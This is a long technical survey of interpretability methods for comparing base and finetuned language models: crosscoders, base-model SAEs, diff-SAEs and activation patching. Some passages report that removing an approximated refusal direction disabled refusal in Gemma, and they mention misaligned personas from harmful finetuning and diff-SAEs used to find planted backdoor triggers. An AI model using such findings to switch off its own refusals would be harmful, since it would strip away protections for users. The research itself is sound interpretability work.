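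A high score can mean that one model lacks the feature, but it can also mean that the translation failed. One latent with the top score made Llama generate text about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen generate repetitive sentences about "the user". Qwen can presumably represent a floating island, even if this map did not produce the right direction.

A random sample of latents with the top score raises the same doubt. Those from Llama's group include latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and those from Qwen's group include latents for leap years and the Django web framework. These descriptions are specific and easy to understand, as one would hope if reserved room reduces polysemanticity, but it is not obvious why only one model would have these latents. Both groups also contain latents for hacking instructions, violence and sexually explicit text, and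 the researchers suspect that many of these are false positives. They note that an exclusive latent indicates a difference in how the models represent something, and that the other model may spread the same concept over several directions.

Interpretability scores are fairly high. Among latents that were active at all, 87 percent of Qwen's and 80 percent of Llama's had a detection score of at least 0.8. However, the test mixed each latent's ten strongest examples with ten random texts, so a polysemantic latent could pass if it responds strongly to one subject and weakly to several others. The detection score averaged 87.8 percent over the whole dictionary for both the dedicated and the standard crosscoder. About nine tenths of the dedicated crosscoder's latents are shared, so only a large improvement in its exclusive latents would show in this average.

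The design did find more differences that matter for behaviour. The standard crosscoder gave one broad latent for text about authoritarian governments, especially China's, and about 1,900 other latents ranked as more exclusive than that one. The dedicated crosscoder gave a similar latent and, depending on the training run, separate ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. With only 1 percent of the latents reserved for each model, the broad latent still appeared but the narrower ones did not. This fits the idea that a crosscoder with limited room merges finer distinctions or leaves them out.

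These real-model tests compared Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further, but not a base model with its own finetuned version. The models in each pair differ far more than a base model and its finetune, so they may have many more exclusive features to fill the reserved groups. The researchers report that, in preliminary runs on base models and their finetunes, the method could struggle because of "mirror features", similar sets of exclusive latents in both models, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also found. The dedicated design may still help with chat finetuning, but no published result shows it working there.

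### Does BatchTopK leave the pressure in place?

BatchTopK removes the L1 penalty, but its selection still favours shared latents, so the pressure on exclusive ones should remain. The test on the artificial data with 2,048 concepts supports this, since all three crosscoders used BatchTopK and learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. Reserving latents shortened the delay but did not remove it.

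The same pressure seems to exist in real models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the finetuned-specific latents are still denser than the shared ones. For this comparison, they counted a latent as finetuned-specific if its latent scaling ratio was at most 0.3.

The team then trained two ordinary SAEs on the same layer, one on the chat model's activations and the other on the difference between the chat and base activations. Finetuned-specific latents in these SAEs were about as dense as the other latents. This is expected under the competition argument, because an SAE trained on the chat model alone gains nothing extra from a feature that the base model also has, and a feature that is equally strong in both models largely cancels out in the difference.

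The result also weakens the alternative explanation that chat features are more common. If that fully explained the gap, the SAE trained on the chat model should have shown it too. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the SAEs found many more finetuned-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the additional ones may be rarer. But a crosscoder with limited capacity would be expected to leave out rare features in particular.

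Minder and colleagues found the BatchTopK crosscoder's finetuned-only latents highly interpretable, even though they are active often. Many of these latents are active mainly on template tokens, which recur in every conversation, so a latent can be active often and still have one meaning. With BatchTopK, the main drawback of limited capacity may therefore be that rarer changes get no latent of their own, as *Delta-Crosscoder* argues for narrow finetuning.

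## Are they new concepts, or old ones used in new places?

A finetuned-only latent can have one clear meaning and be absent from the base model on the texts where it is active, yet still represent a concept that the base model uses on other texts. Such a latent reflects a real difference between the models, but finetuning changed when the concept is active rather than creating the concept.

The main reason to suspect that these features are old concepts used in new places is that the base-only and finetuned-only latents are so similar. If finetuning added some concepts and deleted others, the two groups should be about different things. In Anthropic's comparisons, they were often about the same things, such as chatbot behaviour, and the two groups were nearly equal in size.

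### Why the exclusive latents come in similar pairs

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already found that crosscoders don't force the two groups to be equal and that chat transcripts in the training text didn't cause the symmetry. Crowding in the dictionary doesn't seem to cause it either, because the groups stayed symmetric when the researchers relieved the crowding by designating some latents as shared.

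They find it plausible that finetuning changes the contexts in which a concept appears. In their example, the base model has a feature for an assistant refusing a request. The finetuned model has a similar feature that also includes what the user asked, or that tends to occur together with a feature for the context. The two features are then active on different tokens, which is a problem for a crosscoder because each latent has a single activation strength for both models.

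Splitting such a concept into two exclusive latents, one for each model, reduces the crosscoder's reconstruction error when the models represent the concept on different tokens. Suppose refusal has the same direction and length 1 in both models, and each model represents it on 100 tokens. On tokens where both models represent it, a shared latent can reconstruct it fully, removing a squared error of 2 per token. On tokens where only one model does, the shared latent still adds the same amount to both reconstructions. It does best by adding half the length to each, which removes only 0.5 of the squared error of 1. A pair of exclusive latents removes all the error in both cases.

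| Tokens on which both models have the concept | Error removed by one shared latent | Error removed by a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 190 | 200 |
| 50 of 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 20 of 100 | 120 | 200 |

If the overlap is 90 tokens, the second latent removes only 10 more, so its place in the dictionary would probably be more useful for another concept. If the overlap is 20, it removes 80 more. Each concept that splits this way adds one latent to each group, so the groups have equal numbers of latents and similar content.

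This does not explain the imbalance in Gemma 2 2B, where chat-only latents outnumbered base-only ones. Latent decoupling can also produce similar pairs, but the latents in those pairs would be active on the same tokens. Minder and colleagues found that most of the matching pairs in their L1 crosscoder were mainly active in different contexts, as expected from reuse.

### Three linked latents for each concept

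The tied crosscoder is a variant that allows each model to use a concept at its own times. Its latents come in groups of three: one for tokens where both models have the concept, one for the base model alone and one for the finetuned model alone. If their strengths for group *j* are sⱼ, pⱼ and qⱼ, the reconstructions are:

ĥᵇᵃˢᵉ = bᵇᵃˢᵉ + Σⱼ (sⱼ + pⱼ) dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ

ĥᶠᵗ = bᶠᵗ + Σⱼ (sⱼ + qⱼ) dⱼᶠᵗ

Each group has only two decoder vectors, one per model. On a harmful request where only the finetuned model represents refusal, qⱼ might be 5 and the other two strengths zero. The finetuned reconstruction then gains 5dⱼᶠᵗ and the base reconstruction gains nothing. On a letter of refusal, where both models represent the concept, sⱼ is active instead and uses the same decoder vectors. The finetuned-only latent is therefore linked to the concept it extends. If the shared latent in a group is never active,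 this link is uninformative, and the other two are ordinary exclusive latents.

Without an adjustment, the penalty would be the same for activating the shared latent as for activating the other two together, so its designers added a factor that favours the shared latent. They trained the tied crosscoder on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 16,384 groups and 250 million tokens of web text and chats. They then counted how many tokens activated each latent, and used the ratio of finetuned-only to shared activity to measure how novel the chat model's use of a concept is.

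In group 10615, the finetuned-only latent was active on about a fifth as many tokens as the shared one. On chat data, its strongest examples were the assistant's refusals. On web text, the base-only latent's strongest examples were also refusals, in question-and-answer exchanges and replies to requests. Group 14643 also covered refusals in chats, but its base-only latent was most active on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's refusals therefore seem to draw on at least two kinds of ordinary writing, people's refusals of requests and professionals' warnings that they are not giving advice.

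Other groups show smaller shifts. The latents in one group activate at the end of an exchange between a user and an assistant. The base-only latent activates mostly on the line break before the next "User:", while the finetuned-only latent activates mostly on a special token that ends a text. Both models apparently represent the end of the exchange, but on different tokens.

Base-only and finetuned-only latents also looked more monosemantic than those of a standard crosscoder. However, this is a judgement from reading examples, and the tied version has about twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents. More surprisingly, whenever a finetuned-only latent was active on some tokens, the shared latent in its group was active on more. On that evidence, chat finetuning created no wholly new latent. But the penalty encourages grouping loosely related uses together, and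 the crosscoder's designers suspected that a weaker preference for shared latents might reveal some new ones.

### Linking blue with green

Nobody knows for certain which concepts finetuning reused in the Gemma chat model, so the same researchers made a small change of their own. They collected web texts that continue with "blue" or "green", cut each text just before the colour, and finetuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B to predict the missing word. They trained the first copy on the correct colours. For the second, they swapped the colours in half of the texts, so that it learned to associate each colour with the other. Neither copy needed a new concept, because the original model already had several latents for each colour.

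A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies nevertheless produced an exclusive latent for each copy. Both latents had "blue" and "green" among their top three promoted tokens, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Changing how often two existing features occur together was enough to make each model appear to have a feature the other lacked.

The result is less clear when the swapped copy is compared with the original Gemma. The crosscoder again gave the swapped copy an exclusive latent for blue and green, but the original had no exclusive counterpart. The nearest match was a shared latent with a cosine similarity of 0.91. So an altered correlation doesn't always produce a symmetric pair of exclusive latents. The researchers also used relative decoder norms of 0.3 and 0.7 as the cutoffs for exclusivity, so a latent can count as exclusive when one model's decoder vector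 is only about twice as long as the other's. Latent decoupling could also produce a similar pair.

A related measurement on the Gemma base and chat models also suggests reuse. For each chat-only latent in a standard crosscoder, the researchers found the most similar base decoder vector among the shared and base-only latents. They did the same for each shared latent, leaving out its own base vector. The chat-only latents had closer matches than the shared ones did. Reuse may not fully explain this, because a polysemantic latent that points along the average of several features would also resemble many others.

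### Reading the finetuned model with the base model's dictionary

If finetuning mostly reuses concepts, an SAE trained only on the base model should also work on the finetuned one. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on the base and chat versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on web text at an early, a middle and a late layer of each base model. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

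Switching from web text to chats, while keeping the base model, raised the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained by about 5 percent. Then switching to the chat model added only 2 to 3 percent, so the change of text mattered more than the change of model. The Qwen SAEs lost hardly any explained variance. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which leaves less for chat finetuning to add.

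Good transfer might only mean that finetuning barely changed the activations. To test this, the researchers kept only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17 percent of the total. They then divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the base and chat activations. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary captured part of what had changed.

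They also found that, of the latents active in either model on these tokens, between 10 and 50 percent were active in both. With 100 active in each, the models shared between about 18 and 67. Galichin and colleagues call the change "feature drift", meaning that the concepts stay the same but finetuning changes when they are active.

SAEs do not always transfer this well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that transfer depends on the model and the finetuning. It adds that some latents may carry over even when the SAE as a whole performs poorly on the finetuned model.

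A more basic objection to treating good reconstruction as evidence of reuse is that old latents might also approximate a new concept. In the example from the beginning, the latents for "asks for instructions" and "dangerous subject" could reconstruct any activation made of two positive numbers, including one that pointed exactly in the refusal direction. A base dictionary with those two latents and no refusal latent would therefore reconstruct refusal perfectly. Real activations are harder to reconstruct because they have thousands of dimensions, but an SAE with 65,536 latents can also combine them in many more ways, so it might still approximate a new concept well.

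#### Refusal in the base model's terms

Galichin and colleagues tested this more closely by studying refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Following Arditi and colleagues, they computed a refusal direction in the chat model by subtracting its average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Finally, they used the top latents from each ranking to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.

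| | 64 latents chosen in the chat model | 64 latents chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Harmful prompts answered safely after removing the approximation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Harmless prompts refused after adding the approximation | about 50% | under 5% |

The two sets shared only 5 latents. Removing the chat-selected approximation disabled refusal about as well as removing the true direction did. This suggests that existing latents, now active on harmful requests, are part of how the chat model refuses.

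Base latents may not make up all of the refusal direction. The approximation has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with that direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The rest could be spread over base latents outside the top 64, or it could be something the base dictionary doesn't contain. The overlap of 5 is also hard to interpret. The researchers read the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break, so some of the difference between the two sets could come from the tokens.

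#### Finding one behaviour or finding everything

A base SAE seems to work best when researchers know which behaviour they want to explain. Galichin and colleagues cite several such cases. Researchers at OpenAI found latents for a "misaligned persona" in a base model. These latents became stronger when finetuning on harmful data made the model misbehave broadly. Others found a direction for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. This direction already exists in base models, and training on reasoning strengthens it.

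When researchers applied a base SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B without a particular behaviour in mind, the latents that looked most specific to the chat model were not interpretable. The researchers could not say why. Template tokens might have disturbed the activations, the base and chat models might differ too much, or the SAE might have been too small. OpenAI's researchers had also kept only latents that strongly affected the behaviour they were studying, which isn't possible when looking for unknown changes. The persona result is therefore weak evidence that a base SAE would give a readable list of everything that chat finetuning reused.

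### When the direction itself has changed

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies existing SAEs to a chat model before and after further training. It argues that because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its latents is a real change in the model. That is correct, but when a latent stops activating, the model may have lost the concept or may now represent it along a different direction, which the fixed SAE doesn't detect. Similarly, if a latent is found in the finetuned model, failing to find its direction in the base model does not show that the base model lacked the concept.

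*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) followed features over a model's training and found that their directions kept drifting after their meanings had formed, and settled only late. The refusal directions in the base and finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B are nearly unrelated, which may be another case of a direction moving.

A crosscoder can represent a concept with a single latent even if the concept's direction differs between the two models. This may explain why some shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had two decoder vectors that were unrelated or opposed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues support this explanation with artificial data. The more they rotated the shared features between the two models, the lower the cosine similarities the crosscoder found. But the crosscoder can match the two directions only if the concept is still active on mostly the same texts.

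Each method therefore has a blind spot:

| What finetuning did to the concept | Base SAE applied to both models | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, new texts | the same latent, active on new texts | a finetuned-only latent |
| New direction, same texts | the latent fades | a shared latent with low cosine similarity |
| New direction, new texts | no matching latent | a finetuned-only latent |
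| Created it | no matching latent | a finetuned-only latent |

Using both methods would identify the first two cases but would not distinguish the last two from each other. A concept that has changed both its direction and its contexts may be so different that whether it counts as "old" is partly a matter of definition.

Changing the penalty doesn't help. BatchTopK discourages splitting a concept only on tokens where both models have it. On tokens where only the finetuned model has it, latents for reused and new concepts reduce the error in the same way, and nothing in the loss connects a reused concept's latent to its shared counterpart. Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Comparing each finetuned-only latent's decoder vector with those of the shared latents would be an easy partial check. A close match suggests reuse, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it.

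In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on the text-only Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on activations from a version finetuned to answer questions about images. They then measured how far each latent's decoder vector had turned. They selected the latents that were active on images and among the quarter that had turned most, about 5 percent of all latents. Some of these now responded to spatial relations such as "above" or "left of". Removing one such latent could lower the model's accuracy on questions about that relation by 8 to 16 percentage points, with almost no effect on general questions about images.

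So finetuning gave these latents a role in a skill that the text model could not have had. It is less clear that 5 percent of the model's concepts changed, because some quarter of the vectors will always have turned the most, however little they turned. The measurement also doesn't show whether the text model's concept of "above" moved to a new direction or the SAE reassigned a latent to something the model had newly learned. Naghashyar and colleagues say the features "emerge or reorient", which leaves both possibilities open.

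### Does the kind of training matter?

Two papers from 2026 examine whether reinforcement learning creates features. In supervised finetuning, a model learns to imitate complete example answers, whereas in the reinforcement learning studied here it writes its own answers and gets a reward when the final result is correct. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models (Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B) both ways on identical data. They used a crosscoder to compare each finetuned model with its base, then trained another on the base and both finetuned models together, so that a latent could be specific to one model or shared by any two.

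Most latents were shared in every comparison. Supervised finetuning produced many latents nearly exclusive to the finetuned model and a fair number exclusive to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few of either. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised finetuning introduces many specialized features while reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing ones.

The contrast is credible because they used the same data and method for both. But their crosscoders used an L1 penalty that sums the decoder norms, and they did not apply latent scaling. Because of shrinkage, the "many new features" could partly reflect larger changes in the strengths of old features under supervised finetuning. Latents exclusive to the base model also appeared alongside those exclusive to the finetuned model, as would happen if old concepts were reused in new contexts.

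Shi and colleagues also looked at questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. Across five question-answering tasks, they found 50 latents in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active after training. When they amplified these in the base models, between 12.5 and 55.6 percent of the wrong answers became right, depending on the model and task. They infer that the base models had the necessary knowledge but didn't activate it. But the base models had answered all these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only help, and many of the questions were multiple choice, where a changed answer can be right by chance. Amplifying random latents would show how much of the gain came from disturbance alone.

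*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fixed-SAE Track, a method designed partly to detect new features. It trains one SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints (copies saved during training). A feature that appears only late in training can then get its own latent, which it could not in an SAE trained on the starting model alone. That latent's average strength would be near zero at first and rise later.

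Du, Tang and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already a chat model, through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. Only about ten latents changed substantially, mostly near the output. Those that grew stronger represented arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those that weakened were about the content of the problems. About 86 percent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. Adding the strengthened latents' directions to the starting model raised the share of problems it answered correctly in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 percent. The fully trained model scored 17.5 percent. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

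This is good evidence that short training of this kind mainly teaches a model to present answers it can already find. In a separate test, the researchers gave the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 64 attempts at each of 29 problems that the model had solved only after training, and it solved all of them. However, longer training improved the reasoning somewhat, and adding the directions of a set of arithmetic reasoning latents to the starting model reproduced only a small part of that gain. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on sustained computation, which adding a fixed direction cannot supply.

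The evidence against new features is weaker. The SAE learned its dictionary from only the last prompt token of each problem, so it could easily miss a feature that arises in the middle of a solution. Du, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial benchmark in which they know the new features in advance, but their main results come from the mathematics training, where nobody knows whether any new features formed.

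The amount of finetuning probably also matters. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders, which describe a difference using model-specific concepts, become more suitable than base SAEs as finetuning uses a larger share of the total computing power. The experiments that favour reuse mostly involve ordinary chat finetuning or short training runs on small models, where new concepts are least likely.

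## Do these features account for how the finetuned model behaves?

A latent can be specific to the finetuned model and have one clear meaning, yet have little effect on what the model writes. For example, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has a finetuned-only latent, 50586, that is active after jokes. This suggests that the model detects jokes, but later layers might not use that information or might also get it from elsewhere, so removing the latent would change the model's output little.

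Models do represent things that their answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their finetuned versions whether a human or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Laubrock also tested whether the models could judge the truth of negated statements. Classifiers could tell from every model's activations whether a statement was true almost perfectly, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until finetuning corrected them. Someone looking for new features might have missed this improvement, because the base models already represented truth.

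Steering can show whether a single latent affects the output. Minder and colleagues steered Gemma with latent 70149 at the greatest strength they had seen it reach, and Gemma began by refusing the question about making cheese. Steering with the stereotype latent, 20384, made Gemma open with a warning about stereotypes, but only at five times its maximum. In both cases, Gemma went on to discuss cheesemaking. So both latents can influence the start of a reply, but an effect at five times the maximum is weak evidence of what a latent does at its usual strength.

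Steering with one latent at a time also doesn't show how much of the models' overall difference the latents explain. That requires testing many latents together.

### Patching latents into the base model's activations

The patching test starts with the base model's activations and tries to turn them into the finetuned model's, using only the chosen latents. It has four steps:

1. Run the same conversation through both models and record their activations at the crosscoder's layer.
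2. Choose a set of latents. For each one, remove its contribution to the base model's activation and add its contribution to the finetuned model's.
3. Feed the result into the later layers of the finetuned model.
4. Compare this hybrid's predictions for the next token with those of the unmodified finetuned model.

If S is the chosen set, the patched activation is

h_S = hᵇᵃˢᵉ + Σ fⱼ (dⱼᶠᵗ − dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ), summed over the latents j in S

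In the earlier crosscoder example, the base activation was (0, 2) and the finetuned activation was (3, 6). The refusal latent had strength 5, with decoder vectors (0, 0) for the base model and (0.6, 0.8) for the finetuned model. Patching in that latent gives (0, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 6), which is the finetuned activation. Patching in the "dangerous subject" latent changes nothing, because its two decoder vectors are the same.

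Minder and colleagues compare the predictions using the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the finetuned model gives token t the probability p(t) and the hybrid gives it q(t), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all possible next tokens

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and grows when the hybrid gives low probability to tokens that the finetuned model considers likely. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure":

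| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | KL from the finetuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hybrid with no latents patched in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid with some latents patched in | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The divergence in the second row is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. Patching these latents reduces it to 0.07, which removes about 80 percent of the gap.

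### How much of the gap the crosscoder's latents remove

Minder and colleagues applied the test to 512 chats with replies from Gemma's chat model. They averaged the divergence over the full replies and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens of each reply, which they call the first nine tokens.

The base and chat models differed much more at the start of a reply, with a divergence of 1.69 over the first nine tokens compared with 0.482 over full replies. This is plausible because each prediction follows text that the chat model wrote. Once that text contains the first half of a refusal, even a base model can predict the rest. The test therefore measures how well the hybrid predicts the chat model's replies, without requiring it to write any itself.

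Patching in all the crosscoder's latents removed 59 percent of the gap over full replies and 78 percent over the first nine tokens. The researchers also kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the latents don't explain. This removed slightly more of the gap over full replies than patching in the latents did.

The part of the activations that the crosscoder leaves out matters as much for behaviour as the part it captures, even though the BatchTopK crosscoder explains 87 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations. This is possible because the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct whole activations, and most of their content is common to both models. If the difference between the models made up 10 percent of the variance, the unexplained 13 percent could contain all of it.

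The shares removed by the latents and by the error add up to more than 100 percent because KL divergence isn't additive. In the "Sorry" example, the finetuned model's odds of "Sorry" are 9 to 1 and the unpatched hybrid's are 1 to 1. Suppose the latents triple the odds and the error triples them again, which together makes the full ninefold change. Either one alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, which removes 80 percent of the KL divergence but supplies only half of the change in log odds. A recovery of 59 percent therefore doesn't mean that the latents account for 59 percent of what finetuning changed.

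#### Do the most specific latents matter most?

If the relative decoder norm identifies important differences, patching in the latents with the highest scores should remove more of the gap than patching in those with the lowest. To test this, Minder and colleagues took their matched lists of 3,176 latents from the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders and patched in the top and bottom halves of each list separately.

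Under BatchTopK, the top half removed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half removed 6 percent. Under L1, the top half was not more important than the bottom half. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling identified the more influential half, most clearly over the first nine tokens. A larger test of the L1 crosscoder, on 700,000 tokens of conversations with other chatbots, showed the same pattern. Minder and colleagues conclude that the relative decoder norm is meaningful under BatchTopK but an artifact of training under L1.

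The conclusion is reasonable, but the two lists cover different parts of the scale. Every latent in the L1 list scores at least 0.9, so the base decoder vectors are short in both halves. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents score that high, and the rest extend well below 0.9. Lower-scoring latents in that list have two decoder vectors closer in length, and if the vectors also point the same way, patching the latent in barely changes the activation. Some of the contrast between 50 and 6 percent may therefore reflect how much each half changes the activation rather than what its latents represent. Comparing sets of latents that change the activation by equal amounts would separate these two explanations.

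### Patching only the template tokens

Many of the finetuned-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, so Minder and colleagues also tested how much those tokens matter. Their test, which doesn't require a crosscoder, used the chat model's full activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else.

The divergence fell from 0.482 to 0.239 over full replies and from 1.69 to 0.507 over the first nine tokens, closing about 50 and 70 percent of the gap. Over the first nine tokens, a handful of markers thus removed more of the gap than the top half of the BatchTopK latents did across the whole text. The researchers left out the first token of the reply to keep this comparison fair, because the model predicts that token from the last template token, where this method uses the chat model's own activation.

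Later tokens can use information from the template tokens through attention. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested this more widely by swapping the key-value cache, the stored vectors that attention uses to retrieve information from earlier tokens. They finetuned three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then had each original model generate replies using the finetuned model's cache, and vice versa.

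The results depended on the kind of behaviour:

- **Conventions**, such as always replying in German, mostly transferred to the original model.
- **Dispositions**, such as giving harmful advice, transferred to a substantial degree. After finetuning on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned replies 7.2 percent of the time. The original never did, but reading the finetuned model's cache for the whole conversation raised its rate to 4.8 percent.
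- **Capabilities**, such as extracting records in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer. They seem to depend on the finetuned weights during generation.

When Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time, a few tokens caused most of the change, especially those in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the chat template. These tokens were identical in every training example, so finetuning may have stored the behaviour there.

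The agreement with Gemma is encouraging because the models and training differ. But Loos and Eberle mainly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and they found that models relied less on the cache after full finetuning or with higher learning rates. Laubrock also studied two models with checkpoints from each stage of finetuning, and found that the tokens after the text being judged carried the change in authorship judgements from the middle layers onward. Those tokens include the question itself, so this is better evidence that the end of the prompt matters than that template tokens in particular do.

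These experiments replace everything the model has computed at a token, including what a crosscoder would fail to reconstruct, so they show where the behaviour is but not which latents are responsible for it.

### Training on the finetuned model or on the difference

If the crosscoder misses much of the difference between the models because it has to reconstruct both, a dictionary with a narrower task might do better. Some of the same researchers trained two SAEs on Gemma that offer a way to check this, one on the chat model's activations and one on the difference between the two models' activations.

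Sorting the latents of the chat model's SAE by latent scaling finds interpretable ones that the base model lacks, but it can miss a concept that finetuning extended to new texts. Suppose the chat model represents refusal on 100 tokens and the base model represents it equally strongly on 60 of them. An SAE may give refusal a single latent with a ratio of about 0.6, so the latent doesn't look specific to the chat model. A crosscoder can give the other 40 tokens their own finetuned-only latent.

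The SAE trained on the difference is called a diff-SAE. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which uses diff-SAEs to study models with planted triggers, defines the input as

Δh = hᶠᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ

Otherwise, the diff-SAE works like an ordinary SAE. In the crosscoder example, Δh is (3, 6) − (0, 2) = (3, 4), so the diff-SAE needs only a refusal latent with strength 5 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). It doesn't need a latent for the dangerous subject because both models represent it equally.

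In the patching test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction removed 88 percent of the gap, and its error removed only 30 percent. The advantage was larger when the researchers used only latents whose latent scaling ratios were low:

| Latents patched in | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE with 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | over 40% | 37% |

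The SAE trained on the chat model also removed only about 10 to 20 percent at the two cut-offs. The diff-SAE has many more latents below these cut-offs, but its lead doesn't depend on a huge dictionary. When the researchers trained diff-SAEs with as few as 2,304 latents, the number of dimensions in the activation, and kept 100 active per token, the results changed little (last column).

The diff-SAE explained 82 percent of the variance in its input, compared with 91 percent for the chat model's SAE, but it accounted better for the chat model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise that doesn't affect their output. A dictionary can leave out such noise without making its predictions much worse.

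But high recovery doesn't show that individual latents are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some parts at their random starting values. Both produced similar KL divergences when their reconstructions replaced the model's activations. The 88 percent recovery is evidence that the diff-SAE's dictionary as a whole keeps the behavioural difference. Although the experiment used ordinary SAEs, it gives a reason to also read and test the diff-SAE's latents, which is still needed to see whether they divide that difference into meaningful parts.

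Subtraction also discards information. If the base activation is (3, 6) and the finetuned one is (0, 2), the difference is (−3, −4), which could mean that finetuning removed refusal or that it added something pointing the opposite way. If finetuning rotated a concept's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), which is not the concept's direction in either model. A crosscoder can avoid both problems because it keeps a decoder vector for each model.

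A compromise would be to train a crosscoder partly on the difference. If eᵇᵃˢᵉ and eᶠᵗ are its reconstruction errors for the two models, the loss could include

‖eᵇᵃˢᵉ‖² + ‖eᶠᵗ‖² − 2γ eᵇᵃˢᵉ · eᶠᵗ

With γ at 0, this is the usual crosscoder error. With γ at 1, it equals ‖eᶠᵗ − eᵇᵃˢᵉ‖², so it penalizes only errors in reconstructing the difference, much as a diff-SAE does. Intermediate values would combine the two objectives. The diff-SAE researchers discussed this idea but had not yet tried it.

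### Tracing a single prediction to a latent

The patching test averages over many tokens, but someone investigating a model usually wants to know why it wrote a particular word. Two other researchers developed a method for this in a two-week project, also using a diff-SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their diff-SAE had about 18,000 latents.

First, they choose a token where the base and chat models' predictions diverge strongly. Second, they calculate how the divergence would change if they added a tiny amount of each latent's decoder vector v to the base model's activation. This is the derivative

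∂KL / ∂λ at λ = 0, when the activation becomes hᵇᵃˢᵉ + λv

Third, they select the latent with the most negative value, since its direction reduces the divergence fastest. Unlike the patching test, this uses the base model's later layers.

In one of their examples, the chat model replied to an inappropriate request to translate a phrase. At one point in the reply, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, but the chat model wrote "you". When the researchers let the base model continue after a quotation mark, it translated the phrase 92 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent after "you". Adding the selected latent's direction raised the base model's probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence at that token.

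A derivative describes only very small changes, so it can mislead about large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to use gradients to choose promising candidates quickly and then check them with exact patching. The direct intervention on "you" is such a check for that latent. The derivative also doesn't account for how strongly the latent is active on the token, so a direction could score well because adding it would help, even if the chat model makes little use of it there.

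#### A latent that suppresses a word

The same researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from a latent and collecting the tokens where it ranked among the three most helpful. For each one, they listed the words whose probability the chat model raised or lowered most compared with the base model. They ranked the raised words by

pᶠᵗ(t) ln(pᶠᵗ(t) / pᵇᵃˢᵉ(t))

These are the individual terms of the KL sum. Swapping the two models gives the ranking for lowered words.

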